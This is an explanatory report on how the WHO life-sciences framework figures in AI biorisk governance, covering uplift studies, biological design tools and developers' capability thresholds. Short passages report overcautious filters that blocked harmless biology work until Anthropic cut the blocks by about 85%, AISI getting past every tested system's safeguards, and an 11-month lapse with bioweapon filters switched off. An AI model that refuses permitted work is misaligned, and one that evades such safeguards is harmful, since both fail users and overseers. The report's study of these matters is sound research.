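# The WHO Global Guidance Framework for the Life Sciences in debates on AI-enabled biological risk

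## Who cites the framework when writing about AI and biology, and why?

The *Global guidance framework for the responsible use of the life sciences* is voluntary guidance that the World Health Organization (WHO) published in 2022. It deals with biorisk, the chance that an accident or misuse of the life sciences harms people, animals, plants or the environment. It also deals with dual-use research, which scientists do for peaceful purposes but whose results someone could use to cause harm. Since 2023, governments, research institutes and AI developers have argued over whether AI makes biological misuse easier and how to govern it.

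People who cite the framework in work on AI and biology mostly do so when discussing the oversight of risky research in general. For measures aimed at AI models, they tend to cite other sources, often the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), an American nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological threats. Timing may partly explain this. WHO launched the framework on 13 September 2022, as the news column *Public health round-up* reported, and OpenAI released ChatGPT eleven weeks later.

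### An endorsement, two definitions and a template

The clearest endorsement is the first item of the *APP3 Statement on the Importance of Biosafety and Biosecurity*, issued in 2024 by an expert group within the Global Health Security Agenda, a partnership of nearly 70 countries. In it, the group committed to supporting the framework's implementation but singled out no recommendation. The group could have written its one-sentence description of the framework from the launch notice alone, since the wording is nearly identical. In both, the framework "calls on leaders and other stakeholders to mitigate biorisks" and to govern dual-use research safely. The endorsement is good evidence of WHO's standing among health-security officials, but it gives little reason to think they had worked through the text.

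In the same item, the group commended WHO for its guidance on large multimodal models (AI models that handle images and other data as well as text), which contains more than 40 recommendations on their use in health. It also backed the Tianjin Biosecurity Guidelines, ten principles for scientists' codes of conduct. But the group took its main demands on AI-enabled biology from *The Convergence of Artificial Intelligence and the Life Sciences* (2023), a report for NTI by Carter, Wheeler and colleagues, rather than from WHO's guidance on biology or AI. It reproduced the headings of all six NTI recommendations, in their original order, and called for urgent action on them.

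INHR's *Recommendations to Governments on Mitigating AIxBio Risks* (2025) uses the framework more exactly, adopting its definitions of biosafety and biosecurity and adding an AI version of each. It mentions WHO only in two footnotes to these glossary entries. INHR, which has offices in Geneva and a parent organisation in the United States, co-hosts a dialogue among American, Chinese and other experts, mainly about military AI. In May 2024 the dialogue convened a working group on "AIxBio", shorthand for the overlap of AI and biology. INHR published the resulting twenty recommendations in December 2025, with endorsements from organisations in China, Russia, India, the United States and several other countries.

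| Term | WHO's definition, as INHR gives it | INHR's extension to AI |
|---|---|---|
| Biosafety | Containment measures and practices that prevent unintended exposure to biological agents and their accidental escape | AI safety measures against known faults in models, such as hallucination (confident false output) or misaligned output, that could have grave unintended consequences |
| Biosecurity | Protection, control and accountability for biological agents, data, equipment, biotechnologies, skills and information, to prevent unauthorised access, loss, theft, misuse, diversion or release | AI security measures to prevent the same six things from happening to sensitive biological data, model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and AI tools that could materially assist misuse |

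WHO's definition of biosecurity is easy to adapt to AI because it already covered data, skills and information as well as physical samples. INHR could therefore keep the whole list of things to prevent and change only what needs protecting. Stealing a model's weights is comparable to stealing a sample, because the thief can run the model without the developer's controls.

The word "release" in the definition is hard to apply to AI models, because developers routinely release them on purpose, whereas laboratories try never to release a dangerous pathogen. It is unclear whether the definition covers a developer deliberately publishing the weights of a biological model, since the publication is authorised. INHR addresses that case separately, asking governments to weigh the benefits and risks of different release approaches, including fully open ones, and to consider when regulation might be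 appropriate.

The term "biosafety" fits AI less well. WHO's definition is about containing a biological agent, whereas an AI hallucination does harm when a person or an automated laboratory acts on it, rather than by escaping. By then, the laboratory's ordinary precautions matter as much as the quality of the model. INHR's use of "biosafety" for AI is close to what AI developers call safety, but limited to errors that could have grave results.

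INHR notes that many terms in this field have no globally agreed definition, and offers its glossary only for use with its own recommendations. Wording from a UN agency was probably the least contentious choice for a text that Chinese, Russian and American bodies would all endorse. INHR draws on the framework only in its glossary. Its proposals for testing models before release, setting capability thresholds (levels of model ability that call for stronger safeguards) and screening DNA orders do not cite the framework, and on codes of conduct it refers to the Tianjin guidelines.

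The framework does much more work for Zhang (2026), in *A national framework for managing dual-use research of concern*. Zhang, of the School of Population Health at UNSW Sydney, proposes a national programme for research whose misuse could cause significant harm. It has eleven parts, six to prevent incidents and five to respond to them, phased over three years and beyond. The foundation is a national strategy aligned with the WHO framework. Under it a government would:

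- define which research is of concern, and who is responsible for it among ministries, regulators, funders and institutions;
- screen all publicly funded life-science research, once at the funding stage and again at the institution;
- send high-consequence projects to an additional, independent review.

Zhang also draws on ISO 35001, a voluntary international standard for managing biorisk in laboratories, and on a 2024 US policy for dual-use research that an executive order overtook in May 2025. A table of the evidence behind each part of the programme lists the WHO framework among the principal sources for four of the eleven parts: national governance, emergency plans, protection of frontline workers, and public communication. The parts on laboratory cybersecurity and publication safeguards, where AI matters a good deal, rely mainly on other work. For AI-enabled protein design, Zhang cites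 a 2025 NTI report, which repeats the division of labour in the health-security statement. Zhang presents AI mainly as a reason to act quickly. None of the eleven headings concerns AI models, and AI developers are missing from the list of groups that the programme must involve.

Zhang classifies the framework as non-binding, with no means of enforcement, and wants legislation or an executive order to make the national version last. The paper is modest evidence that the framework is useful, because it has one author and 37 sources, the records of the initial search are incomplete, and Zhang offers the programme for governments to adapt and evaluate.

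Other papers may cite the framework only as a general pointer to the policy literature. The bibliography of *An Early Warning of Emerging Biosecurity Risks in Frontier LLMs* (2026) lists it between a statement from the International Dialogue on AI Safety and an article in *Science* on the need to govern AI and biosecurity, which suggests this kind of use.

### Reports that leave it out

Carter and colleagues never mention WHO or the framework, although they published thirteen months after its launch and supplied 79 endnotes. They interviewed more than 30 experts, held a workshop in August 2023 and then wrote six recommendations of their own:

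1. An international "AI-Bio Forum", where AI developers and biosecurity experts would agree on good practice, raise new risks and decide how to handle information too dangerous to publish.
2. Faster national rule-making, with several experiments at once and expiry dates on the experimental bodies.
3. Wide adoption of safeguards that already existed: testing before release, channels for users to report hazards, training models to refuse dangerous requests, and access through an interface so that users never hold a copy of the model.
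4. Research on harder questions, such as who should have access to biological design tools (AI models trained on biological data to predict or design proteins, genomes or other biological parts) and whether limits on computing power or training data would do any good.
5. Stronger screening of orders for synthetic DNA, including legal requirements, and customer checks at more kinds of supplier, such as contract laboratories.
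6. More money for pandemic preparedness, including AI tools for early detection and rapid response.

Carter and colleagues give funders, institutional review bodies and publishers a part in checking AI models for misuse, and the WHO framework likewise covers research from the funding decision to publication. This similarity could come just as well from ideas that had circulated among biosecurity specialists for years as from the framework. Carter and colleagues also argue that traditional regulation cannot keep up with AI, and they ask national governments for something "radically new", which gives them little reason to cite existing guidance.

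The forum is the proposal with the clearest result. According to NTI's *AIxBio Global Forum* page, NTI began planning it in 2024 and held the first meeting that year, with more than 25 biosecurity professionals, AI experts and policymakers. It now has two working groups, one on biological design tools and one on horizon scanning, risk assessment and evaluations. Its public record so far consists largely of warnings and surveys of the field. A 2026 survey found that progress in AI and biology was outpacing governance, which was roughly the starting point of the 2023 report. There is less evidence of the global norms that Carter and colleagues hoped the forum would establish.

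Progress on the other proposals has been uneven. In 2023 no country required DNA providers to screen their orders. The following year the White House issued a screening framework, and the US National Institutes of Health attached requirements on buying synthetic DNA to its funding. There has been much less progress on safeguards for biological design tools. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) cites a survey of 375 such tools in which only 3% had any safeguards.

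The Forum's best-known product is NTI's *Statement on Biosecurity Risks at the Convergence of AI and the Life Sciences*, which more than 40 people have signed since 2025. It warns that AI could help more people cause harm with biology and make the worst harms worse, and it calls on governments, industry, academia, philanthropy and civil society to develop safeguards together. It does not mention WHO, but this is weak evidence of what the signatories think of the WHO framework, because the statement names no treaty, law or guideline, not even the Biological Weapons Convention.

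The framework's absence from the Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Biological Risks* (2026) matters more. The federation, an American policy organisation, brought over 50 experts together in Washington in June 2025 and published the findings with three background papers. One of those papers catalogues existing tools for reducing risk. Under research governance, it lists American policies on dual-use research and enhanced pathogens. Under international norms, it lists the Biological Weapons Convention, the Australia Group (countries that coordinate export controls), the OECD's AI principles and the G7's Hiroshima process on AI. The framework would fit in either category, but the paper doesn't list it. A second paper describes how the meaning of biosecurity has widened, and cites a 2024 journal article for this rather than WHO's definition.

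The catalogue's audience explains the omission better than the framework's lack of legal force does, since the OECD principles are voluntary too. Nearly all of the Federation of American Scientists' policy options address Congress, the executive branch or AI developers, and for AI safeguards the catalogue cites the US AI Safety Institute, since renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The options also show how much of the 2023 NTI agenda remained undone: better evaluation of models, stronger DNA screening, managed access to risky capabilities and clearer responsibilities within government.

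*The whack-a-mole governance challenge for AI-enabled synthetic biology*, a 2024 literature review, omits the 2022 framework from its table of global biorisk standards, though it includes the 2004 edition of WHO's laboratory biosafety manual and the International Health Regulations of 2005. The table draws on the literature under review, so the omission may mean that the framework was not yet widely cited in writing about AI and synthetic biology. The evidence is weak, though, because the table covers only some of the standards discussed in that literature.

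The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio et al.) aims to synthesise evidence without making policy recommendations. Most of the measures in its biology section concern AI models, DNA orders and outbreak detection. The section only briefly mentions improving laboratory biosafety and biosecurity worldwide, although these are the framework's main subject.

### People in common

Some of the same people appear across these documents. Nicole Wheeler co-wrote the 2023 NTI report, belongs to the Forum, signed its statement and helped write the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. The UK AI Security Institute provided part of the secretariat for that 2026 report. Jason Matheny and Sella Nevo of RAND, an American research organisation, took part in NTI's 2023 consultations, and Nevo now sits on the Forum. Cassidy Nelson of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, signed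 the Forum's statement.

Personal links to WHO are harder to confirm. Jaime Yassif, an NTI vice president and co-author of the 2023 report, and Anita Cicero of the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security appear to have contributed to the framework. Maria Espona, a member of the Forum and a signatory of its statement, appears to sit on a WHO advisory group. The Forum's lists give Espona's affiliation as ArgIQ and don't mention WHO. Yassif's biography in the 2023 report mentions the US Department of Defense, the funder Open Philanthropy and work on the Global Health Security Agenda, but not WHO.

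Organisations overlap more visibly. Five of those that endorsed the INHR recommendations, which borrow WHO's definitions, also have someone on the Forum: Concordia AI, Sentinel Bio, the United Services Institution of India, Tianjin University's biosafety centre, and the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science, which NTI itself incubated. The Forum is therefore unlikely to have left the framework out of its statement simply because members did not know about it.

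Shared membership does not prove that WHO's framework influenced NTI's work. Ideas could have passed from WHO's drafting groups to NTI, or the specialists could have brought the same ideas to both. Yassif's earlier work on the Global Health Security Agenda might explain why that body adopted the NTI list, but the body cites the published NTI report and could have found the list there without a personal connection.

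## What have studies found about AI's effect on biological risk?

Studies suggest that AI helps people plan biological work more than it helps them carry it out. That conclusion depends heavily on one large laboratory trial of models from mid-2025, and newer models no longer make some of the mistakes that hindered its participants. Biological design tools have improved too, but there is much less evidence on whether they make anyone more dangerous.

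Discussions usually start from the distinction between large language models (the general-purpose AI models behind chatbots) and biological design tools in *Artificial intelligence and biological misuse* (Sandbrink, 2023). Large language models could let more people cause harm, because they gather scattered knowledge, explain it to beginners and point out problems the user had not thought to ask about. Biological design tools could make the worst possible harm more severe, because they might help skilled groups, including governments, design agents more dangerous than those found in nature.

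Sandbrink also expected the two risks to merge. A language model might operate a design tool for someone who couldn't use it alone, help turn designs into physical samples, or eventually outperform the specialised tools. This was largely speculative in 2023, as Sandbrink acknowledged when calling for studies that compare AI with an internet search.

### How an uplift study works

In a typical uplift study, researchers randomly assign volunteers to two groups. One group can use AI and the internet, and the other can use only the internet. Both get the same task, and graders score the results, ideally without knowing who had AI. The uplift is the difference between the two groups' scores.

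The internet-only group matters because so much biological information is already public. In *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024), Peppin, Reuel and colleagues criticise a 2023 exercise by Soice and colleagues for lacking one. In that exercise, students with no scientific training used chatbots to plan a biological attack, and Soice and colleagues concluded that language models would make pandemic agents widely accessible. Without an internet-only group, they could not tell how much the students would have found with a search engine.

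Even a good uplift study measures only part of biorisk. Researchers can't ask volunteers to make a weapon, so they set a safer task that needs some of the same skills. They also choose who takes part, so they can't show how many people would attempt something dangerous. Sandbrink suggested that an AI assistant might increase that number by making laboratory work look more achievable. Average results can also mislead, since a real attack might depend on one unusually capable person rather than on the typical volunteer.

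In *What Did We Actually Measure?*, Batalis (2026) suggests asking what any AI safety test measured and which claims that measurement supports. Test scores are especially easy to mistake for estimates of risk. In *AI Biosecurity Benchmarks and Real-World Risk*, Turner (2026) examines how much the two differ.

### Planning on paper

In a 2024 exercise that is now mainly of historical interest, RAND divided 45 people with varying knowledge of biology and language models into groups and asked them to plan a biological attack. Some groups had a language model as well as the internet. Their plans did not score significantly higher than those of groups with only the internet, meaning that chance could easily explain the gap. OpenAI ran a similar study of GPT-4 the same year with 50 biology PhDs and 50 undergraduates, and also found no significant uplift. Studies of this size can miss a real effect.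 RAND presented its findings as exploratory and did not rule out that later models would help.

Newer models have done much better. In its December 2025 *Frontier AI Trends Report*, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) compared non-experts who used leading models with a group who had only the internet. The AI users had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible plan for a virology experiment, with a confidence interval of 2.8 to 7.9. If 20% of the internet group had succeeded, for example, an odds ratio of 4.7 would mean that about 54% of the AI users did.

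The two results do not form a clean trend, because RAND scored plans for an attack and AISI scored plans for an experiment. But better models probably explain much of the difference between them. AISI first saw models write feasible protocols in late 2024, and it confirmed in a laboratory that selected ones worked.

Models now also beat specialists on many written tests. On AISI's biology questions about experiments that have gone wrong, experts scored 44% and the best models scored almost 1.9 times as high. According to METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialities.

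### The laboratory trial

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested whether this kind of help from large language models carries over to the laboratory. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, worked alone on five tasks that together represented the work of making a virus from its genetic sequence. The tasks used a virus not known to cause disease as a stand-in.

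The researchers gave 77 participants the latest models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the safety classifiers that normally screen conversations. They blocked AI for the other 76. Everyone had the internet, a fully equipped laboratory and four hours of training in using language models, but nobody had a teacher or a written procedure. The staff who judged the results did not know which group a sample came from.

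The main measure was success at all three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. In the table, a ratio above 1 means the AI group did better. P is the probability that the AI group would lead by at least that much if AI made no difference, and researchers usually want it below 0.05.

| Measure | AI group | Internet group | Ratio | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three core tasks | 4 of 77 (5.2%) | 5 of 76 (6.6%) | 0.79 | 95% interval 0.24 to 2.62 |
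| Growing cells | 68.8% | 55.3% | 1.25 | P = 0.059 |
| Growing cells, regular attenders only | 51 of 64 (79.7%) | 40 of 64 (62.5%) | 1.28 | P = 0.025 |
| Core tasks, estimate from a statistical model | – | – | 1.32 | 95% interval 0.69 to 2.35 |
| A typical task of this kind, estimate from the same model | – | – | 1.42 | 95% interval 0.74 to 2.62 |

The trial does not show that AI was useless, because the interval around the main result is so wide that AI could have cut the success rate to a quarter or made it 2.6 times as high. Hong and colleagues planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. Because so few people succeeded, they had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds.

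Most of the other results point to modest help. The AI group succeeded in growing cells about six days sooner and in fewer attempts. It also had a higher completion rate on 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked across the last four tasks. The statistical model, which pools evidence from all five tasks, gives an 85.5% probability that AI helps at least a little with a typical task of this kind. It also suggests that an effect larger than 2.6-fold is unlikely.

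These secondary results deserve less weight than the main one. The researchers chose the pooled analysis after the trial. The only significant difference in success at a single task appears when they exclude 25 people who dropped out or missed too many sessions. That difference is one of several comparisons, so it could be due to chance.

### Why didn't AI help more?

One explanation is that laboratory work depends on tacit knowledge, skills that people learn by doing and struggle to describe. Both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single language model, perhaps because copying someone handling cells is easier than following a description. The AI group's confidence in AI also fell during the trial, while the group without AI became more confident that it would have helped them.

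Heavier users of AI did no better at growing cells, but in AISI's own laboratory studies, people who used the model more were more likely to succeed. AISI gives no figures for this, and the most determined participants may simply have asked more questions.

The tacit-knowledge explanation fits the trial's results less well than it first seems. Growing cells was expected to be hard to learn without a mentor, but more than half of the internet group managed it. Assembling DNA was far harder, and part of the difficulty was in work done on a computer.

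In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), from RAND and the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio, reviewed the AI group's conversations and laboratory notebooks. Before the hands-on part of the DNA task, participants had to choose the right pieces from a supplied set and a suitable way to join them. The original analysis credited 56 people with requesting the right pieces, but many had also requested wrong ones and then used those. Only 29 people used a combination and a method that could have worked, and 12 of them (41%) succeeded.

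Bad advice from the models therefore explains part of the disappointing result, though it's hard to say how much. The 29 who chose correctly may have been more capable than the rest, in which case the others would have done worse than 41% even with perfect advice. Rodriguez and colleagues also found that 2026 models avoid several of these mistakes and cope better with poorly written questions. That is a good reason to expect more uplift today, but confirming it would take a new trial with novices.

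### The other steps to harm

In December 2024, Peppin and colleagues raised the broader objection that tests of what a model knows, or of how well people plan with it, leave out most of what someone must do to cause harm. Besides having the knowledge, that person must obtain materials and equipment, make the agent, test it and release it. They concluded that the evidence did not support popular fears about the models of the time, and they asked for research on the whole chain of steps. They also noted that the evidence came from a narrow base, since one contractor, Gryphon Scientific, had worked on three of the four studies they compared.

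The 2025 trial partly addresses the objection because it tested hands-on work, which earlier studies had examined only with a handful of people or over short periods. Its main result supports the suspicion that good answers do not easily lead to good laboratory work. But Hong and colleagues supplied the laboratory and materials, split the work into separate tasks and simplified some of them. They did not test whether a novice could set up a laboratory or complete a whole project. No ethical trial could test the final steps, so evidence on those has to come from other sources, such as the history of failed weapons programmes.

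The evidence on planning has changed more since 2024. No controlled study had clearly found significant uplift then, but AISI now has. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because their tests could not rule out that the models would give novices meaningful help. With those safeguards, ordinary users get less help than the trial's participants did, but AISI has found ways past the safeguards of every system it has tested. The time experts needed to do this did rise, from ten minutes to more than seven hours between two models released six months apart.

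### Biological design tools

Research on design tools mostly measures what the tools can do, and very little of it examines what people achieve with them. The review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) cites a count of 1,107 tools across 76 countries, with almost as many released in 2023 and 2024 as in the previous four years combined. The count probably comes from RAND and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, whose 2025 *Global Risk Index for AI-enabled Biological Tools* scored 57 leading tools on their potential for misuse. The index put 13 in its highest category, and most of these were fully open. The scores are judgements about the tools' capabilities, and nobody has run a trial like Hong's to measure how much the tools help a would-be attacker.

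*The Age of AI in the Life Sciences* (2025), a report by the US National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine, found that existing tools could design simple molecules, including toxins, but could not design a new virus, largely for lack of suitable training data. Someone would still have to make any design in a laboratory. But later in 2025, researchers at the Arc Institute and Stanford University used a genome model to design complete viruses that infect bacteria, and some of them worked. Such viruses do not infect people, but the result makes it harder to assume that AI cannot design whole genomes. Data remains a critical bottleneck, according to NTI's *AIxBio Horizon Scan Spring 2026* (2026).

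General-purpose models have begun to help with parts of biological design, much as Sandbrink expected. In its 2025 report, AISI found that language models with access to web search and specialist software could retrieve the DNA sequences needed to design plasmids, circular pieces of DNA used in genetic engineering. AISI judged that this might shorten the design work from weeks to days, though the models still struggled to complete a whole design on their own.

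Plasmids have many ordinary uses in biology, and designing one is much simpler than designing a pathogen. The result still matters because the same model can explain biology to a beginner and do part of the design work. It is therefore becoming harder to treat wider access and worse harm as separate problems with separate groups of users.

OpenAI's tests of its GPT-6.2 model have also become more like research than like an exam. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) describes exploratory tests of whether the model can predict the outcome of unpublished experiments, invent methods in computational biology and carry out a simulated laboratory workflow.

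AI agents that write code could also weaken attempts to restrict design tools. Some developers withhold some information about a tool to protect its commercial value or limit misuse. AISI's *Can AI coding agents rebuild biological AI tools from a paper?* (2026) explains that this may fail if an agent can work out the rest. AISI and SecureBio tested this in *ReproBAIT* (2026), giving agents limited design details and no internet access. The agents reproduced selected functions, but none clearly rebuilt the most complex tool. The researchers also found moderate evidence that agents had memorised relevant material in training, so success with a well-known tool may not carry over to an unfamiliar one. Withholding information seems to offer some protection for now, mainly for the most complex tools.

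### Laboratories, institutions and awareness

The WHO framework concentrates on laboratories, institutions and scientists' awareness of risk. Research on AI most supports the focus on laboratories. NTI found that the gap between what AI can do on a computer and physical laboratory work is still a significant constraint, and a language model can't supply equipment or materials. Controlling who can use a laboratory therefore remains valuable even if AI makes knowledge easier to get.

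Inexperience is a much weaker protection. In the 2025 trial, more than half of the people without AI learned to grow cells within eight weeks, with no teacher. In *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, written for SecureBio, Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026) draw on about 60 years of collective laboratory experience to warn biosecurity professionals against relying on inexperience.

AI's mistakes also matter for accidents, which the framework covers as well as misuse. Hong and colleagues found that models often gave participants incorrect DNA sequences and reagents. Such errors count as a limit on uplift in a study of misuse, but a beginner who trusted them in an ordinary laboratory could be a biosafety problem. Uplift studies mainly measure success, so they are a poor guide to how serious that problem is.

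Institutional oversight looks better suited to design tools than to chatbots. Peppin and colleagues argue that using design tools effectively takes advanced knowledge of biology and machine learning, so many people who could misuse them probably work or train at institutions that could review their projects. A novice using a chatbot at home has no institution in that position. This advantage will shrink if general-purpose models let people without that knowledge do the same design work.

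None of these studies tested whether making scientists more aware of risk reduces misuse. But Peppin and colleagues found that AI safety researchers and biorisk management specialists rarely cite each other's work, which suggests that AI safety researchers might benefit from efforts to raise awareness.

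## Can rules made for biology research govern AI models?

Rules made for biology research can only partly govern AI models. Biologists have spent decades working out which experiments could lead to disaster, and AI developers can test their models for many of the same dangers. Methods for supervising experiments carry over less well, because a model may have millions of users and nobody can take back its weights once the developer has published them.

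### From risky experiments to risky capabilities

Pannu, Bloomfield and colleagues (2025), in *Dual-use capabilities of concern of biological AI models*, argue in detail for borrowing from the rules for biology research. They started with the 13 experimental outcomes that require a risk assessment under the US government's May 2024 policy on dual-use research, then paired each outcome with things an AI model might do to bring it about.

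Nine of the outcomes concern pathogens and toxins in general. They include making a pathogen spread more easily, cause worse disease, infect new hosts or resist treatment. Four concern pathogens that could cause a pandemic. If the policy would flag an experiment meant to make a virus more transmissible, a developer should test whether a model can design that change. Most of the list was a forecast, because when Pannu and colleagues wrote, scientists had fully demonstrated only one of the AI capabilities on it, designing viral variants that escape immunity.

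Pannu and colleagues want developers to test for these abilities in general, rather than for how a model handles particular pathogens. Many older rules rely on lists of named organisms, but a list can't include an agent that nobody has designed yet. Biosecurity specialists had made this complaint for over a decade, and American policy had already begun to judge experiments by their likely results, so this approach is fairly easy to borrow for AI models.

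Testing for every possible harm would take too much effort, so Pannu and colleagues put pandemics first. A toxin can kill many people, but it doesn't spread from one victim to the next. They acknowledge that ordinary biosafety practice gives more attention to common, smaller accidents. Putting pandemics first makes sense when testing time is scarce, but it would do little to prevent accidents caused by a chatbot's bad advice.

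They want the tests done before deployment, while the developer can still change the model or restrict access to it. They also want developers to disclose, before training and testing a model, what safeguards they will require, so that nobody can adjust the rules to suit the results.

The tests for AI models need improvement. A language model can be tested with written questions, but a model trained on DNA has to be tested with a computational task. Confirming that a dangerous design works would require making it in a laboratory, so the US government has asked for harmless substitutes.

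Pannu and colleagues base their argument on US policy without bringing in WHO, though Anita Cicero apparently contributed to both their paper and the WHO framework. US policy has since changed. In May 2025, Executive Order 14292 told federal agencies to stop funding certain foreign "gain-of-function" research, which gives pathogens new or stronger abilities, and to suspend other dangerous work of this kind until new rules were ready. According to *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, the new policy arrived in July 2026. It bans federal support for defined types of dangerous gain-of-function research and sets up risk-based oversight for other life-science research. The 13 outcomes still reasonably describe what could go wrong, but a developer can no longer present them as current US policy.

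*Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, published in September 2026, also contains a proposal to extend review across a model's whole life. Before the work begins, reviewers would consider its purpose, its risks and any safer alternative. Developers would then screen the training data, test the model before release, control who can use or retrain it, and monitor it afterwards. Other organisations would have duties too:

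- cloud providers would enforce limits on access;
- DNA suppliers would check customers and compare related orders;
- laboratories would require a person to approve dangerous steps in automated work;
- funders would make support conditional on a biosecurity review.

The proposal is close to how biosafety already works, with several precautions in case one fails. It cites a 2022 WHO publication, probably the framework, but only for a point about how hard it is to verify compliance. Its main weakness is that monitoring and access controls work only if someone still controls the model.

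### How a threshold triggers safeguards

The largest developers already tie safeguards to test results. Before releasing a model, they estimate how much it could help someone make a biological weapon, using written tests, expert attempts to draw out dangerous help, and sometimes uplift studies. If the model reaches a capability threshold, or they can't rule out that it has, they apply stronger safeguards.

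Specialists tend to like this approach. RAND's *Biosecurity governance across uncertain artificial intelligence futures* summarises a workshop that RAND Europe and NTI held with about 25 experts alongside the 2025 AI summit in Paris. Participants strongly supported "if-then" rules, which link a measurable trigger to a response agreed in advance. They also suggested that WHO and UN institutes could host coordination across sectors, which is different from supplying the rules.

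The thresholds below come from Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (July 2026 version), OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, and Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (April 2026 version).

| Developer and threshold | What the model could do | What the developer promises |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, known weapons (CB-1) | Significantly help people with basic technical training make and use a chemical or biological weapon that could cause catastrophic damage | Filters on conversations, exemptions for trusted users, continuing searches for ways around the filters, and protection against theft |
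| Anthropic, novel weapons (CB-2) | Replace the rare specialists whom a well-funded team would need to develop a new weapon, with consequences on the scale of COVID-19 or worse | Protections at least as strong, covering more kinds of use, plus advice to policymakers on detection and response |
| OpenAI, High | Amplify existing routes to severe harm | Sufficient safeguards before deployment |
| OpenAI, Critical | Open unprecedented new routes to severe harm | Safeguards during development as well, whether or not OpenAI plans to deploy the model |
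| Google DeepMind, Critical Capability Level | Create severe risks unless the company adds safeguards | Plans made in advance to reduce the risk when a model reaches the level |

These definitions leave a lot to judgement. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a 2025 commentary, points out that OpenAI's High threshold for biology could mean helping 0.01% of novices or all of them. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* calls the April update an improvement but criticises the company for relying on internal judgement with little outside accountability. Anthropic concedes that it can't yet specify in detail which tests will show that a model has crossed a threshold.

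None of the three policies appears to cite WHO. They refer more often to AI law. In May 2026, for example, OpenAI (2026) published a separate document explaining how its practices fit California's frontier AI law and the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models. OpenAI said the Preparedness Framework remained the foundation of its approach.

The clearest example of biology rules influencing AI policy is Anthropic's "AI Safety Levels", introduced in 2023 and "modeled loosely" on US biosafety levels. Biosafety levels require stricter precautions in laboratories that handle more dangerous biological agents. Anthropic planned to require stricter controls for more capable models, with a list for each level.

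Anthropic still uses the scheme's levels to describe the protections on existing models, and "ASL-3" is still its name for those in the first row of the table. But when it rewrote the policy in February 2026, it stopped defining levels for future models because it had found fixed lists of controls too rigid. Under the new policy, developers should instead make a strong argument that their safeguards are good enough for the risk.

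The difficulty probably comes from the comparison itself. Microbiologists can assign precautions to a known virus because they have handled it for years, but Anthropic was trying to specify precautions for abilities that no model yet had. Its new approach is closer to dual-use review, in which scientists justify a project before starting it. An institution or funder decides whether that justification is good enough, whereas Anthropic mostly judges its own arguments. Outside reviewers comment on some of its risk reports, and Anthropic says third-party oversight would be better.

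### Anthropic's rulings in autumn 2026

Anthropic's recent decisions show that it matters which threshold a model reaches. In its September 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5.5, Anthropic treated the model as having reached the threshold for known weapons. In its *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5.1, from the same month, it treated that model the same way and put it below the threshold for novel weapons, though "with some uncertainty". In November, Anthropic decided that the newer Mythos 5.2 also fell short of the novel-weapons threshold. The commentator Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, agreed but doubted that such tests would give advance warning of a sudden jump in ability.

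Anthropic then released one model as two products. Anyone can use Fable, which has strong biology safeguards, while biomedical organisations can apply for access to Mythos (Anthropic, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026). Laboratories similarly let trained staff handle material that visitors can't touch. This is probably the most successful borrowing from biology so far, although it only works because Anthropic keeps the model's weights private.

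Even then, the safeguards need constant adjustment. Constantin (2026) reported in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* that Anthropic had cut blocks on biology by about 85% because the filters were stopping too much harmless work. Fable 5 still refused dual-use tasks in fields such as virology and toxicology.

Voluntary safeguards can also fail without anyone outside the company noticing. *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (Constantin, 2026) describes an 11-month lapse. Anthropic disclosed it in its August risk report, which is a reason to publish such reports. A regulated laboratory, however, doesn't rely only on its own staff to discover that a safety system is off.

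### A company wants to publish a protein-design model

Suppose a company has trained a model that designs new proteins and wants to publish the weights so that researchers anywhere can use and adapt it. Its managers consult the WHO framework, which has six general steps for putting it into practice and a checklist for private companies.

The framework would help the managers organise the decision. They would consider biorisk before setting a release date, make somebody responsible for it, consult people outside the product team and encourage staff to raise concerns. A small company without a biosecurity specialist might otherwise do none of this. The framework would also lead them to consider honest users who make mistakes.

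The framework has no tests for AI models and no score at which a company should hold one back, so the managers will have trouble deciding what to test. They could use the list from Pannu and colleagues, with harmless proteins as stand-ins. If they found that the model was good at redesigning a protein to look quite different but keep its function, that ability could be valuable in medicine. It could also help someone get a dangerous order past a DNA supplier, because suppliers have often screened for resemblance to known hazards.

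*Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* rates protein design as a moderate risk by itself, and a higher one when the user can also obtain DNA. The managers don't know which of their future users will be able to obtain DNA, and the field has no standard capability thresholds for them to consult.

A chatbot can learn to refuse a dangerous request, but most protein models work with sequences and cannot detect a user's intent. Developers could instead remove dangerous data before training. The developers of Evo 2, a model trained on DNA, left out viruses known to infect humans, but other researchers partly restored the missing ability by training the model on 110 of them. Other methods make published weights harder to retrain, though attackers who understand these methods can recover some of what the developer tried to block.

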